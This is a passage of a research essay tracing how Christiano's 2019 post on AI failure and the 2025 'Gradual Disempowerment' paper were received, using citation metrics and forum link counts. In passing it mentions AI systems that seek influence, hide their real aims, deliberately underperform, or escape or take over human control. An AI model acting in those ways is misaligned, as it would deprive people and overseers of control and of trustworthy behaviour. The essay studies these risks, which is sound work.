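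The word "aligned" causes a similar difficulty. Kulveit said he meant roughly that a system does what its developer wants and approves of, and resolves conflicts between those wishes in a way that isn't egregiously bad. Another reader asked him whether the systems in Part I and in Christiano's second story were much less aligned than that. If they aren't, the first row of the table exaggerates the difference between the old and new arguments.

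### Are the stories too vague?

Ozzie Gooen, who works on forecasting, called both the 2019 post and the 2025 paper hand-wavy. He saw no clear steps from a world full of capable AI to one that people no longer control, and he could imagine AI managing complicated societies better than humans. He wanted to know which factors decide the outcome, and suggested looking for benchmarks, such as the wisdom of commonly used AI services. He also expected good AI forecasts to warn people before they gave a system a foolish instruction.

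Some readers replied that people might ignore the warnings, or that individuals had already lost control of ordinary life. Gooen asked for measurements of this loss of control. One of the readers admitted to having looked for decades without finding a satisfactory measurement.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest some measures, including the share of major company decisions that AI makes and the complexity of legislation. But they list as an open question when human influence becomes critically weak, so nobody could yet use these measures to tell how close the danger is. Davidson also complained that he couldn't see concretely how presidents and the heads of AI companies would lose power. Richard Ngo had made a similar complaint about Part II, and Kulveit and colleagues answer it only in part. They explain the incentives in much more detail than Christiano did, but they don't estimate how strong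 those incentives are.

### Would people fight back?

In August 2026 Jedlička argued that gradual scenarios leave out conflict. He thinks Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, describes only feedback that makes matters worse and treats the public as onlookers. People have often resisted disruptive technology. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters went on strike partly over AI. Jedlička expects more resistance as AI threatens skilled professionals, who may be better at organising.

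He imagines politics dividing between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the AI industry, and opponents who have lost work or independence. He also doubts that disempowerment would spread evenly around the world, because the European Union, China and the United States have different laws and institutions.

Jedlička calls one possible result a "social singularity". The term adapts "technological singularity", a point at which AI progress becomes explosive. In a social singularity, people's expectation of explosive progress causes an upheaval before the technology arrives. They might then delay or prevent the technology, which would make the prediction self-defeating.

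His criticism is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss protest and explain why automated policing might make it ineffective. But that explanation only applies once policing is automated, and they say little about resistance before then. If institutions serve people because they need them, people have the most power to resist at the beginning.

The historical evidence doesn't clearly support either side. Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, even though employers and armies at the time still needed people. He also accepts that events could follow a gradual scenario for a long time before a sudden revolt. He adds that suppressing the revolt might delay change for decades, which could give the authorities time to automate the police.

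## Does the 2019 post fit the pattern of a "sleeping beauty" paper?

The 2019 post does not fit the pattern on the forums, where most of the early discussion took place. A sleeping beauty gets hardly any citations for years and then gets many, which is nearly the opposite of the post's history. People linked to the post 35 times in its first nine and a half months, and the yearly number of links peaked in 2022, more than two years before *Gradual Disempowerment* appeared.

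However, researchers designed the tests for journal articles, and a work can be famous in one community and unknown in another. The result also depends on how one defines "hardly anyone" and "many".

### Van Raan's criteria

Eugene Garfield, who founded the Science Citation Index, began using the term "delayed recognition" in 1980. Anthony van Raan later introduced the name "sleeping beauty" in *Sleeping Beauties in science* (2004). He looked at how deeply and how long a paper sleeps, and how many citations it gets when it wakes. In a deep sleep, a paper gets at most one citation a year on average, and in a less deep sleep it gets between one and two. Van Raan examined sleeps of five to ten years and counted citations over the following four years. The weakest awakening he recorded had at least 21 citations. His counts exclude self-citations.

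Of about a million articles from 1988, only 41 slept deeply for ten years and then received 21 to 30 citations in the next four, and only seven others received more after an equally deep sleep. The most extreme case in van Raan's data was a 1986 paper on supergravity by the physicist Larry Romans. Nobody cited it for ten years, and then other researchers cited it 64 times in the next four.

Van Raan excluded papers that attract many citations soon after publication and considerably more later. He called these "classics".

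A paper can count as a sleeping beauty under one set of criteria but not another. *Forsaking your own* (Mir and Ausloos, 2025) tested Garfield's 1980 essay on delayed recognition. Garfield required a paper to have ten or fewer citations after ten years, then a tenfold increase by year 20. His essay fails because it had 21 citations by the end of 1990, but Garfield wrote 16 of the works that cited it. Excluding his own citations, the essay had only 10 in its first 25 years and then 20 between 2007 and 2010. Mir and Ausloos call it a clear sleeping beauty by van Raan's criteria, although it is one citation short of the weakest awakening van Raan recorded.

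### A measure without thresholds

Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, avoided fixed limits by calculating a number they called the beauty coefficient, or B. Imagine a graph of a paper's citations in each year, with a straight line from its first year to its best year. If citations grow steadily, they follow the line. If people ignore the paper for a long time and then suddenly start citing it, the early years lie far below the line. To calculate B, one measures the gap in each year, divides it by that year's citations and adds up the results:

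B = Σ from t = 0 to t_m of [((c_tm − c_0)/t_m)·t + c_0 − c_t] / max(1, c_t)

Here c_t is the number of citations the paper gets in the t-th year after publication, c_0 is the number in the year of publication, and t_m is the year when citations peak, at c_tm. The divisor max(1, c_t) equals 1 in a year without citations. Dividing by it makes a gap of a given size count for more when the paper is getting few citations.

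Suppose a paper gets 1 citation in each of its first seven years and 41 in the eighth. The first year is t = 0, so the peak comes at t = 7, and the line from the first year's count to the peak rises by 40/7, or about 5.7, each year. The paper stays at 1 citation until the peak, so the gaps between the line and its count are 0, 5.7, 11.4 and so on, up to 34.3 at t = 6. Each gap is divided by that year's count, which is 1, and the results add up to 120. The gap at the peak is zero, so B = 120.

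B would be 0 if citations had risen steadily from 1 to 41, or if the paper had peaked in its first year. It would be negative if citations had risen quickly at first and then levelled off.

Ke and colleagues also estimate when a paper woke up. The awakening time, t_a, is the year up to the peak in which the citation count lies farthest from the line. One finds it by calculating this distance for each year and choosing the largest:

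d_t = |(c_tm − c_0)·t − t_m·c_t + t_m·c_0| / √((c_tm − c_0)² + t_m²)

For the invented paper, the distance grows by about 1 each year and reaches 5.9 at t = 6, then drops to zero at the peak. The formula therefore gives t = 6, the last quiet year before the burst.

Ke and colleagues calculated B for 22,379,244 papers in the Web of Science, a database that covers most research fields, and for 384,649 papers in physics journals. All had at least one citation, and the oldest were more than a century old. Most papers had a low B, but no natural boundary separated them from the sleeping beauties. The top 1% in the Web of Science started at a B of 33.21 and the top thousand papers at 317.93. The highest B was 11,600. When the researchers randomly reshuffled the citations among the physics papers, without letting any paper cite a later one, no paper scored above 30, so long delays are more common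 than chance would produce.

Users of the measure must still decide how high B must be for a paper to count as a sleeping beauty, as the study *Delayed Recognition* notes. In *Large-scale analysis of delayed recognition using sleeping beauty and the prince*, Miura, Asatani and Sakata (2021) considered only the most cited 5% of papers and took the 1% of those with the highest B. This gave them 36,847 sleeping beauties with a B of at least 72.83, more than twice the threshold for Ke and colleagues' top 1%.

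One famous example is a 1935 paper in which Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen questioned whether quantum mechanics gave a complete description of reality. Ke and colleagues give it a B of 2,258 and an awakening year of 1994. But according to Works in Progress' *Waking up science's sleeping beauties* (2023), the paper caused intense debate and even a headline in the *New York Times*. Researchers had no good way to test its claims until the early 1980s, when progress in laser physics allowed much more conclusive experiments. A high B shows that citations came late, but people may have been discussing the work all along.

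### Counting links to the 2019 post

The same calculation works for the links that GreaterWrong lists below *What failure looks like*. On 27 June 2026 it listed 298, including 94 from comments. GreaterWrong dates each link but gives no yearly totals, so the figures in this table are an original count. The last column counts repeated titles only once, since they are usually the same post published on two forums.

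| Year | All links | Links from posts | Posts without duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 (from 17 March) | 35 | 22 | 19 |
| 2020 | 50 | 29 | 26 |
| 2021 | 33 | 25 | 21 |
| 2022 | 63 | 48 | 39 |
| 2023 | 45 | 36 | 30 |
| 2024 | 26 | 11 | 10 |
| 2025 | 31 | 22 | 17 |
| 2026 (to 27 June) | 15 | 11 | 9 |
| Total | 298 | 204 | 171 |

Links peaked in 2022, so t_m = 3. A straight line from 35 links in 2019 to 63 in 2022 passes through 44.3 in 2020 and 53.7 in 2021. The actual count was 50 in 2020, which contributes (44.3 − 50)/50, or −0.11, and 33 in 2021, which contributes (53.7 − 33)/33, or 0.63. The first year and the peak contribute zero, so B is about 0.5.

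The post was online for only 290 days of 2019. At the same rate, a full year would have brought 44 links, which would raise B to about 0.7. B is 0.6 if only links from posts are counted and 0.5 if the duplicates are removed. All these values are close to zero, which is what B would be if links had grown steadily up to the peak.

Ke and colleagues' formula dates the awakening to 2021, but they developed it for papers with a strong sleeping-beauty pattern. Here, 2021 is just the dip before the peak.

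Even a large increase in links now would probably not make the post a sleeping beauty. If it ends 2026 with 30 links, roughly the current rate, it would need about 355 in 2027 to reach a B of 33.21. That is more than it has received in its whole history. The invented paper reached a B of 120 with a peak of only 41 citations because it had so few beforehand.

The post isn't quite one of van Raan's classics either, because interest did not keep growing. A typical scientific paper's citations peak within a few years of publication and then decline. Links to the post have mostly followed this pattern, apart from the dip in 2021 and the small rise in 2025. This fits the other signs that readers valued the post early, including its first place in LessWrong's review of 2019.

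### What the link count can miss

Comparing the post's average of 45 links a year from 2019 to 2023 with van Raan's limit of two citations a year would exaggerate how well known the post was. Linking takes less effort than citing, and one person can link to the same post in several comments. The count also includes any links by Christiano himself, which van Raan would have excluded.

B is less sensitive to this problem because it depends on the shape of the curve. Miura and colleagues point out that doubling every yearly figure leaves B unchanged, which is true as long as no year has zero citations. Duplicates would therefore affect the result only if they became more or less common over time. They were most common in 2022, when 9 of the 48 posts were duplicates, but 2022 is still the peak without them.

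The list doesn't give the number of AI posts in each year, so it can't show whether the post's share of attention rose or fell. Critch's post about the production web provides a rough comparison. Links to it fell by more than half in 2024, while links to Christiano's post fell from 45 to 26. Since both dropped sharply in the same year, they probably had a shared cause, such as less discussion of this kind of argument or less linking to older posts. In 2025, links to Critch's post fell again, while links to Christiano's rose to 31.

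Miura and colleagues found in Scopus, another large citation database, that the growth of science had increased citations to recent papers but not to older ones. If forums work the same way, growth in the number of posts wouldn't explain a rise in links to an old post, so the rise would be better evidence of renewed interest than it might seem.

However, B would not reflect such a rise, because it ignores everything after the peak. If the post had received 62 links in 2025 instead of 31, B would still be about 0.5. The actual increase, from 26 links in 2024 to 31 in 2025, came entirely from posts. Without duplicates, the number of posts linking to it rose from 10 to 17, while links from comments fell from 15 to 9. Chance could explain much of the change because the numbers are so small, but a revival on this scale is possible, and only the yearly figures would show it.

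The links also don't show which half of the post they refer to. To find out whether interest shifted from one half to the other, someone would have to read each linking post and record which argument it used.

The list also covers mainly one community, which is probably its most serious weakness. Ke and colleagues found that for about 80% of the thousand most extreme sleeping beauties, at least three-quarters of the citations came from outside the paper's own discipline. Wayne Zachary's 1977 study of a small social network, for example, attracted almost no notice for about 30 years, until network researchers began using its data as a standard test for their methods. If economists or political scientists discovered Christiano's post in 2025, this list would show it only if they also wrote on the forums.

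The natural way to check would be to count academic citations by year, but this is hard for anything published outside a journal. For Garfield's essay, which had appeared in his own magazine, Mir and Ausloos found 45 citations in Scopus, 93 in the Web of Science and 205 in Google Scholar. Combining the lists and removing errors left 214, and they found another 20 by searching Garfield's own writings. A forum post that has changed its title would probably cause similar problems. Carlsmith's report and the 2025 paper both cite the post, but two known citations are too few to show a pattern over time, and the forum links don't show whether academics came to it late.

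### Why scientists recognise some work late

Van Raan told the magazine Pesquisa FAPESP that the great majority of neglected papers will remain unnoticed "simply because they are not interesting". The explanations for delayed recognition apply only to the few that turn out to matter.

Some work is too far ahead of what other scientists know. In *Prematurity and Uniqueness in Scientific Discovery* (1972), the molecular biologist Gunther Stent calls a discovery premature if no series of simple logical steps connects its implications to generally accepted knowledge. His main example is Oswald Avery's demonstration in 1944 that genes are made of DNA. Geneticists knew about the result and many considered it important, but they couldn't do much with it because they thought DNA just repeated the same four units and didn't see how it could carry information. At a 1950 symposium marking 50 years of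 genetics, only one of 20 essayists gave Avery's discovery more than a passing mention.

By then, Erwin Chargaff had shown that the proportions of the four units vary between species. In 1952 Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase found that a virus injects mainly DNA into the bacteria it infects. Biologists could now fit the idea into what they knew and accepted it almost at once.

Stent's account distinguishes work that is noticed from work that is used, which citation and link counts don't do. A post could collect hundreds of links from people who find it interesting but don't know how to build on it.

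He also defends the scientists who set premature ideas aside. He quotes the chemist Michael Polanyi, whose own theory of how gases stick to solids met with ridicule because it conflicted with the physics of the time. Polanyi argued that this mistake was unavoidable, because scientists have to presume that evidence against the accepted view is wrong or they would waste their time on errors.

Others blame the scientists more directly. Mir and Ausloos summarise a 1961 article by the sociologist Bernard Barber, who collected cases of scientists resisting new ideas. Some of the ideas went against current thinking, and some came from people who worked in a different specialism or had little standing. Stephen Cole later found that a paper's quality determines its reception, but that the author's reputation also has some effect.

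Ke and colleagues noticed, however, that the top sleeping beauties in physics fall into a few topics, and that papers on the same topic tend to wake together. They suggest that scientists may neglect a premature topic even when well-established authors write about it, as Einstein did in 1935. This supports Stent's explanation over one based mainly on the author's standing.

Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017) tested whether novel work takes longer to gain recognition in *Bias against novelty in science*. According to their summary for the economics site VoxEU, they followed 1,056,936 articles published in 2001 for 14 years. They called an article novel if its reference list combined journals that no earlier article had cited together, and gave more weight to combinations of very different journals. Only 11% of the articles were novel by this measure.

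When only citations from about the first two years were counted, the most novel articles were less likely than others to be in the top 1%. From the fourth year they were more likely to be in it, and over the whole period their odds were 40% higher. Moderately novel articles took at least nine years to show a clear advantage. The success of novel articles came entirely from citations in other fields, and they did no better than ordinary articles in their own.

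This is good evidence that one kind of novel work, articles that cite unusual combinations of journals, is slow to catch on. Such articles may not contain a new idea, though, and an article with a new idea may cite only familiar sources. Christiano's post has no reference list, so nobody could score it this way.

Works in Progress also mentions simpler reasons, such as papers appearing somewhere obscure or readers not knowing what to do with them. In 1962 Osamu Shimomura reported discovering a jellyfish protein that glows green under ultraviolet light. He admitted much later that he hadn't known any use for it. In 1994 Martin Chalfie and colleagues showed that biologists could use it to see what was happening inside living cells, and citations to Shimomura's work increased rapidly.

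### Princes

Chalfie's paper was what researchers call a prince, a later work that draws attention to a sleeping beauty. In van Raan's most extreme case, the prince was a 1995 paper by Joseph Polchinski, who had rediscovered the phenomenon that Romans described. A colleague remembered the older paper, probably because Romans had worked at the same institute. Without that colleague, Polchinski might have received the credit and Romans might have remained unknown.

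Researchers disagree about how to identify a prince. Van Raan chose the first paper to cite the sleeping beauty after its long sleep. Miura and colleagues think this works only if nobody had cited the sleeping beauty before then. They instead look for the work that later authors most often cite alongside the sleeping beauty, provided that work came out within five years of the awakening. They also cite an earlier study in which 4 of 126 sleeping beauties had no prince.

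A prince doesn't have to cite the paper it revives. Mir and Ausloos argue that van Raan's 2004 article revived Garfield's essay, although the article's three references don't include the essay. Of the 187 works that cited Garfield's essay after van Raan's article appeared, 141 also cited van Raan. Mir and Ausloos think the vivid new name, "sleeping beauty", helped, because van Raan's article received 14 citations in its second year, while Garfield's essay took 25 years to receive that many from other people. The revival was weak, since the essay never received more than 19 citations in a year.

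A reference list alone is not enough to identify a prince, because a later paper may revive an older one without mentioning it, or cite an older one that was already well known.

### When an idea spreads without its source

Citations can also fall because an idea has succeeded. The sociologist Robert Merton called this "obliteration by incorporation". A column in the series *This Week's Citation Classic* explains that people stop citing the source of an idea because the idea has become part of accepted knowledge. For example, few people who mention natural selection feel they have to cite Darwin.

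This may be common for important work. In *Hidden citations obscure true impact in science*, Meng, Varol and Barabási (2024) used machine learning to search the full text of papers for passages that clearly credit a discovery without citing the publication it came from. They found that for influential discoveries, these hidden citations outnumbered ordinary ones.

An earlier study, *Assessing Obliteration by Incorporation*, tracked the term "evolutionarily stable strategy", which biologists associate with John Maynard Smith. Among articles with the term in their database record, the share that cited none of the original sources rose to 62% in 2002 and was 53% in 2008. But some of these articles cited another author for the term. The share that cited nobody for it was lower and showed no clear trend.

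Obliteration is easy to claim without evidence. Merton thought it explained why his early work on focus groups got so little attention. Morgan (2021), in *Robert Merton and the History of Focus Groups*, checked the citations and found that the pattern looked more like the rediscovery of a sleeping source than obliteration.

A paper can also look like a sleeping beauty when researchers have long known its idea and only start citing the paper itself later. Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on a method for simplifying large sets of data has a B of 3,978 and woke in 2002, according to Ke and colleagues. But Works in Progress points out that statistics courses were already teaching the method by then.

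Links to Christiano's post have fallen since 2022, which could mean that readers lost interest or that they now take its arguments for granted. A study like the one on Maynard Smith's term could help decide between these explanations by counting the posts each year that use the argument and finding what share of them link to Christiano. "Influence-seeking" would be a better search phrase than "you get what you measure", a common saying that many people use without having heard of him.

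## Did the early stories gain standing after January 2025, and why?

Gradual disempowerment became its own research topic after January 2025, but the older stories gained much less from this than one might expect. People who write about the new topic often call Christiano's 2019 post a forerunner. But across the forums as a whole, writers still link to it for much the same mix of reasons as before, and they did so only about half as often in 2025 as in 2022.

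### What grew

The 2025 paper by Kulveit and colleagues was itself cited quickly. By April 2026, 15 months after it appeared, the online reference site Longterm Wiki listed 49 citations, though it classed only two of them as influential. The count is approximate because the site takes its figures from elsewhere, but it is too high for the paper to be a sleeping beauty.

Academics also began to treat gradual scenarios as a category. Jedlička puts four works dated 2025 into his "new class", including the 2025 paper and Kasirzadeh's. In the third, Krook refers directly to the gradual hypothesis and expects a "slow and irrevocable decline" in human autonomy, until people reach a tipping point and lose control of society to AI systems. In the fourth, Ishizaki and Sugiyama model AI systems that keep improving themselves until they reach a technological singularity, assuming that only limited resources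 stand in the way. That sounds more like the traditional intelligence explosion story than like Part I. Jedlička includes it because it also assumes that AI progress continues without interruption, so the class looks larger partly because he defines it broadly.

Much of the public discussion involved David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist who is one of the paper's six authors and used to lead a team at the AI company Anthropic. He gave a talk in Toronto in July 2025, which was advertised in *AI Safety Thursdays* (Eberschlag and Gibney, 2025). He also organised a workshop called "Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria", according to Forethought, a research organisation that interviewed him for its podcast. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly everything people can.) Rob Wiblin interviewed him for 80,000 Hours on 21 August 2025.

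ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference, includes a "Post-AGI Science and Society Workshop" with the researcher Been Kim as an invited speaker. The workshop's title suggests that it overlaps with gradual disempowerment, but the organisers may have chosen the subject for other reasons.

Duvenaud was involved in all of these events except the ICLR workshop. The events show that an energetic author found interested hosts, which is weaker evidence of independent uptake than Krook's paper or Jedlička's critique. A long critique is evidence of uptake because philosophers don't usually write one about an idea they consider unimportant.

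Duvenaud thought the subject was still neglected. He told Wiblin that ordinary research on preventing AI from escaping human control was "massively underinvested in", and that work on aligning a whole civilisation was even more so in relative terms. But he added that the second problem is much harder to make progress on and, in one sense, less neglected, since nobody opposes better institutions. He saw a lack of work on using language models to help design institutions, from people who believe that getting this wrong could mean losing everything.

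He described the research as being at a "beta" stage. One project, the Gradual Disempowerment Index, is meant to track how much control people are losing, the kind of measurement Ozzie Gooen had asked for. In another, researchers train language models only on text from before a certain date, such as 1950, and test how well the models predict what happened next. If the method works, it could help people predict a policy's effects before adopting it.

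The version of the idea that reached this wider audience draws little on the 2019 post. Wiblin introduces it as the thesis of "a recent paper" and begins with democracy. Duvenaud thinks democracy spread because countries that educated their citizens and gave them political power had better armies and more productive economies. His favourite comparison is with the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and mostly knew the new entrepreneurs, but still missed out on most of the new wealth.

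Wiblin also says people could lose control "even if every AI does exactly what it's told". Christiano's post is about what happens if people fail to make AI do what they intend, so a listener could accept everything Duvenaud says and still doubt Christiano's argument.

### What the recent links are about

If the new research had raised the standing of the 2019 post, many of the recent links to it would probably come from discussions of gradual disempowerment. GreaterWrong lists 39 links to *What failure looks like* from January 2025 to April 2026, counting repeated posts once. This table sorts them by the title of the post that contains the link or, for links in comments, the title of the post being commented on.

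| Apparent subject | Posts | Comments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual loss of control, or the effect of AI on institutions | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| AI systems with harmful goals or hidden behaviour | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| General discussion of AI risk, or unclear | 16 | 10 | 26 |

Judging by their titles, two-thirds of the linking posts have no obvious connection with either half of Christiano's story. Titles are a rough guide, because someone may cite the "whimper" in a general post about AI risk. The two-thirds include *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* and *10 Types of LessWrong Post*. They also include the research directions that Open Philanthropy published on 8 February 2025. Those directions concern technical safety, so the new work on institutions probably had little to do with that link.

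Only two of the 26 posts have "gradual disempowerment" in their titles. One is an essay Jan Kulveit published a few days after the paper, and the other is Tom Davidson's response from August 2025. Two comments also belong in this group, one under the paper itself and one on Gooen's page for short posts, where he had criticised both works. Together, these make up four of the 39 links, or about a tenth.

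Three of those four appeared between 30 January and 5 February 2025. So some readers connected the two works almost immediately, but this produced only a short burst of links. After Davidson's response, no linking title uses the name.

The number of posts linking to the 2019 post rose from 10 in 2024 to 17 in 2025. Kulveit's essay and Davidson's response were two of those 17, so most of the small recovery came from posts that were not explicitly about gradual disempowerment.

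The paper may have had a less direct effect by making people more interested in institutions. Two posts from early 2026, *Economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy* and *The Technology of Liberalism*, could be examples. But the remaining post in this group, *Alignment Is Not All You Need*, is from 2 January 2025, before the paper came out. In 2024, three of the ten linking posts already had titles of this kind, such as *The Market Singularity*. In 2025 and 2026, five of 26 did. These numbers are too small to show a decline, but there is no sign of an increase.

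Readers did not clearly prefer one subject either. The median score was 64 points for posts about gradual loss or institutions, 50 for those about AI systems with harmful goals or hidden behaviour, and 58 for the rest.

### From a comment in 2019 to a paper in 2025

Kulveit already knew the 2019 post *What failure looks like*, because he had commented on it when it was new. He wrote that something like influence-seeking seems to happen inside the human mind, where some patterns try to grow and take control of the whole. He guessed that most minds stay stable because of a sort of mental immune system, people's ability to monitor their own thinking, and limits on how much they can think about.

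In June 2022 Jan Kulveit and Tomáš Gavenčiak started a research group at Charles University in Prague. In *Announcing the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group*, Kulveit, Gavenčiak and Leech (2022) described an "alignment interface" as the boundary between two systems with different goals, such as an AI system and its developers. They complained that researchers usually study one interface and ignore the others. For example, someone working on aligning the first very powerful AI with its creators may assume that the AI will then solve political problems. The group thought the problems at different interfaces were quite likely to interact strongly. An AI that was good at understanding and persuading people would affect politics even if its developers had built it for a narrow purpose.

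One of the group's projects concerned a world with many AI systems, none powerful enough to take over alone. The group thought "molochs" might emerge, which are patterns that start to pursue their own goals, and compared them to Christiano's "influence seeking patterns". Christiano describes those patterns in Part II, although people now usually cite Part I as the forerunner of gradual disempowerment.

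A footnote comes closer to the 2025 argument. Kulveit, Gavenčiak and Leech point out that some collective agents already have more power than individual people. If takeoff is continuous, they expect this to remain true even if machines gradually replace the humans in these collectives. The footnote does not include the later claim that companies and states would then stop serving people.

The announcement also mentions two other future authors of the 2025 paper, David Krueger and Nora Ammann. It lists Krueger's work with Andrew Critch on many AI systems serving many people as one of the approaches closest to the group's own, and it acknowledges Ammann's comments. The paper's first author co-wrote the announcement two and a half years before the paper, so three of the paper's six authors appear in it.

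Kulveit linked to the 2019 post again in April 2023, in *The self-unalignment problem*, which he co-wrote. In February 2025 he said he had been discussing the risks described in the new paper for about a year and a half, so the argument was taking shape by the second half of 2023.

This is good evidence of continuity, but it doesn't show that Christiano's post was the main source. In 2022 the group used the post for one comparison and named other work as closest to their own. The paper also lists Christiano among many predecessors. Kasirzadeh seems more likely to have arrived at a similar idea separately, since her published account doesn't mention the 2019 post.

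Some people thought the group was working on the wrong problem. One commenter on the announcement described "the reigning orthodoxy" as the view that the interface between developers and a single AI is far more difficult and more lethal than all the other interfaces. On this view, involving governments would be hopeless, and anyone who could solve the technical problem should ignore them and solve it. People who agreed would have had little reason to study how institutions might gradually fail, even if they knew the 2019 post well.

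### Two participants on the earlier lack of interest

Zvi Mowshowitz and Kulveit both report that people had trouble taking in the idea. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Mowshowitz wrote that he had been trying to say a version of it, which he called the "Phase 2" problem, for a while "with little success". In Phase 1, people have to align AI and prevent catastrophic misuse. If they succeed, in Phase 2 they have to keep control of the future even though AI systems are more capable and competitive than they are.

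This explains how the idea could seem neglected to Mowshowitz when the 2019 post was already famous. He knew the post well and had left one of the more popular comments under it that year. But he was worried about a danger that would remain after people had solved alignment, and Christiano had described a different one. His complaint is therefore evidence that readers were slow to accept the newer claim, which Critch and Christiano had argued about in 2021.

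Mowshowitz was delighted by the paper and hoped that a more formal and "credible" explanation would finally make people understand. He thought Benjamin Todd, who wrote a summary, had essentially understood the argument, but that the economist Tyler Cowen had not. As Mowshowitz read him, Cowen assumed that humans would own and therefore control every AI, and that any threat must come from AI systems coordinating with one another. Mowshowitz wrote that in some ways this made him feel better, since Cowen had misunderstood the formal version too.

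In a February 2025 essay, Kulveit gave a more psychological account, based on his conversations about the paper's argument. Some people played what he called shell games. They saw that the economy might stop serving people but expected the state to deal with it, and when the conversation turned to the state, they expected the solution to come from somewhere else. Others flinched, meaning their attention moved away when they came close to an unpleasant conclusion.

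Some replies to "Gradual Disempowerment" rely on one system, such as the state, to fix problems in another, such as the economy. This "shell game" is a real weakness, because the paper argues that each system can make the others worse. The "flinch," in which people turn away from an uncomfortable argument, is harder to test, because someone who loses interest may just think the argument is wrong.

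A commenter on the essay argued that readers who expect a faster takeoff, more concentrated power and great difficulty in aligning AI with any goal would find the scenario unlikely from the start and see no need to work through the details. The commenter thought this was enough to explain why so many people didn't engage with it.

Both accounts come from people who wanted the argument to succeed, and neither writer could know how many readers had understood it without saying so. The accounts also explain why interest was low better than why it grew, because people who avoid unpleasant conclusions should have avoided them in 2025 as well.

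### Did a name and a formal paper make the difference?

The most obvious change in January 2025 was that the idea got a memorable name and a long, carefully structured paper. If these made the difference, we would expect later authors to use the name and cite the paper, and Krook and Jedlička do both. The conference version of the paper, by Kulveit and colleagues, also gave academics something more respectable to cite than a forum post.

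Earlier versions had names too, but "Phase 2" did not catch on, and neither "structural risk" nor "the production web" led to a comparable amount of work. Critch and Krueger had also written a long formal report in 2020, so the format wasn't new. A name and a paper probably helped, but they can't have been enough by themselves.

The argument had also improved. A long-standing objection to Part I was that people would repair the damage. One LessWrong commenter argued that Sam Clarke's reasons for expecting the damage to be permanent held only if the AI systems sought power. The commenter cited YouTube, which at first recommended whatever people were most likely to click on and later changed its system to learn from human feedback.

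Kulveit and colleagues answer this objection without assuming that AI seeks power. YouTube needs viewers, creators and advertisers, so it has reasons to fix a system that annoys them. If companies and states no longer needed people, they would have less reason to fix such systems. A reader who had dismissed Part I because of this objection could reasonably take the new paper more seriously without thinking any better of the 2019 post.

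A good formal paper may reduce the number of links to an older post. Before 2025, someone who wanted a reference for gradual loss of control might have cited Christiano for lack of anything better, but the 2025 paper is now the more natural choice. This fits the small number of recent links that concern the subject, but confirming it would require studying the posts that cite only the new paper.

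### Deployment, takeoff and a growing field

Links to the 2019 post *What failure looks like* peaked in 2022, before most people had used a system like ChatGPT. Only two of that year's 63 links are from December, the month after ChatGPT's release, and the total fell the following year. Chatbots and other AI products might have made gradual failure easier to imagine, but the links don't suggest that this sent readers back to the post.

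Some readers, including Mowshowitz, had recognised the story in current events from the beginning, but the deployment of AI systems gave later authors better examples. Duvenaud told Wiblin that politicians might gradually become "passthroughs" for systems like ChatGPT. He expected this to work well at first, because good politicians already rely on advisers and AI advice could make them more effective. In 2019, readers would have had to imagine the AI adviser as well as the politician relying on it. Such examples may have made the new paper more persuasive, but they didn't help the old post as much.

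Several of the people most interested in gradual disempowerment don't expect slow change, which counts against another possible explanation for the growth, that more people came to expect a slow takeoff involving many AI systems. Duvenaud thinks the world will most likely go some way towards gradual disempowerment and then either fail at alignment or suffer a much faster takeover. Mowshowitz quotes an estimate that an irrecoverable loss of control could be one to five years away, even though human extinction would take 10 to 20.

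The timing is also wrong, since the survey of August 2020 had already found specialists losing confidence in sudden takeover. Stories of sudden takeover kept appearing afterwards, and Jedlička's list of accounts in which AI rapidly seizes control includes works from 2025 and 2026. The comment on Kulveit's essay suggests that expectations about speed affect whether a person finds the gradual story worth considering, but there is little evidence that those expectations changed around January 2025.

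In 2025, links to the older gradual-failure stories rose for the 2019 post but fell for Critch's production web. If the growth of AI research had simply brought more attention to everything in the field, both should have risen. Growth is a better explanation for some of the new paper's citations, since there were more researchers who could cite it. Only a comparison with other AI safety papers from early 2025 would show how much of the paper's success was due to the size of the field.

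### Did readers turn from Part II to Part I?

Some early readers, such as Rohin Shah, found Part II more convincing than Part I. Gradual disempowerment resembles Part I more closely, so its growth might mean that opinion has shifted.

Writers on gradual disempowerment, such as Davidson and Collins, prefer Part I. One reader of the 2025 paper put the chance of gradual disempowerment, or of an extreme concentration of power that ends democracy, at around 40%. The same reader thought scheming, in which an AI system hides its real aims as in Part II, was much less likely.

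However, someone writing about gradual disempowerment will naturally cite the half of the post that resembles it, so such a citation doesn't show a change of mind. About as many of the recent links seem to concern harmful goals or hidden behaviour as gradual loss. Titles from this period include *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance*, about AI systems that deliberately do worse than they can, and *Does an AI Society Need an Immune System?*, which recalls Christiano's term for attempts to suppress influence-seeking.

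The best evidence would be the same people's opinions before and after 2025. Kulveit's record doesn't show a simple switch, since he commented on both parts in 2019, borrowed from Part II in 2022 and helped write a paper that quotes both in 2025. Duvenaud, who worked on more conventional safety problems at Anthropic, told Wiblin that he was still very worried about a sudden loss of control, and he saw gradual disempowerment as an additional danger.

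### Forerunners in hindsight

A successful new work can change how people see older ones, because readers who know where an idea led start to notice its earlier versions. If this happened to the 2019 post, any new credit for it should have come mainly from people interested in gradual disempowerment and started soon after January 2025. The post's reputation among other readers should have changed little.

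This explanation fits the evidence better than the others. A reader had linked to the post under the new paper by 30 January 2025. Collins's reading list and the essay *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* later treated the post as a forerunner. The overall pattern of links on the forums hardly changed.

People who first find Christiano's post in a reading list on gradual disempowerment may also think it is more similar to the 2025 paper than it is. They will probably notice the slow decline in Part I but may overlook how much of his argument depends on misaligned AI.

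Some early stories benefited more from hindsight than others. Critch's production web story is arguably closer to the new thesis, because he argued that aligning individual systems would not be enough, yet the number of links to his post kept falling. Jedlička introduces the gradual hypothesis without mentioning Christiano's post or Critch's.

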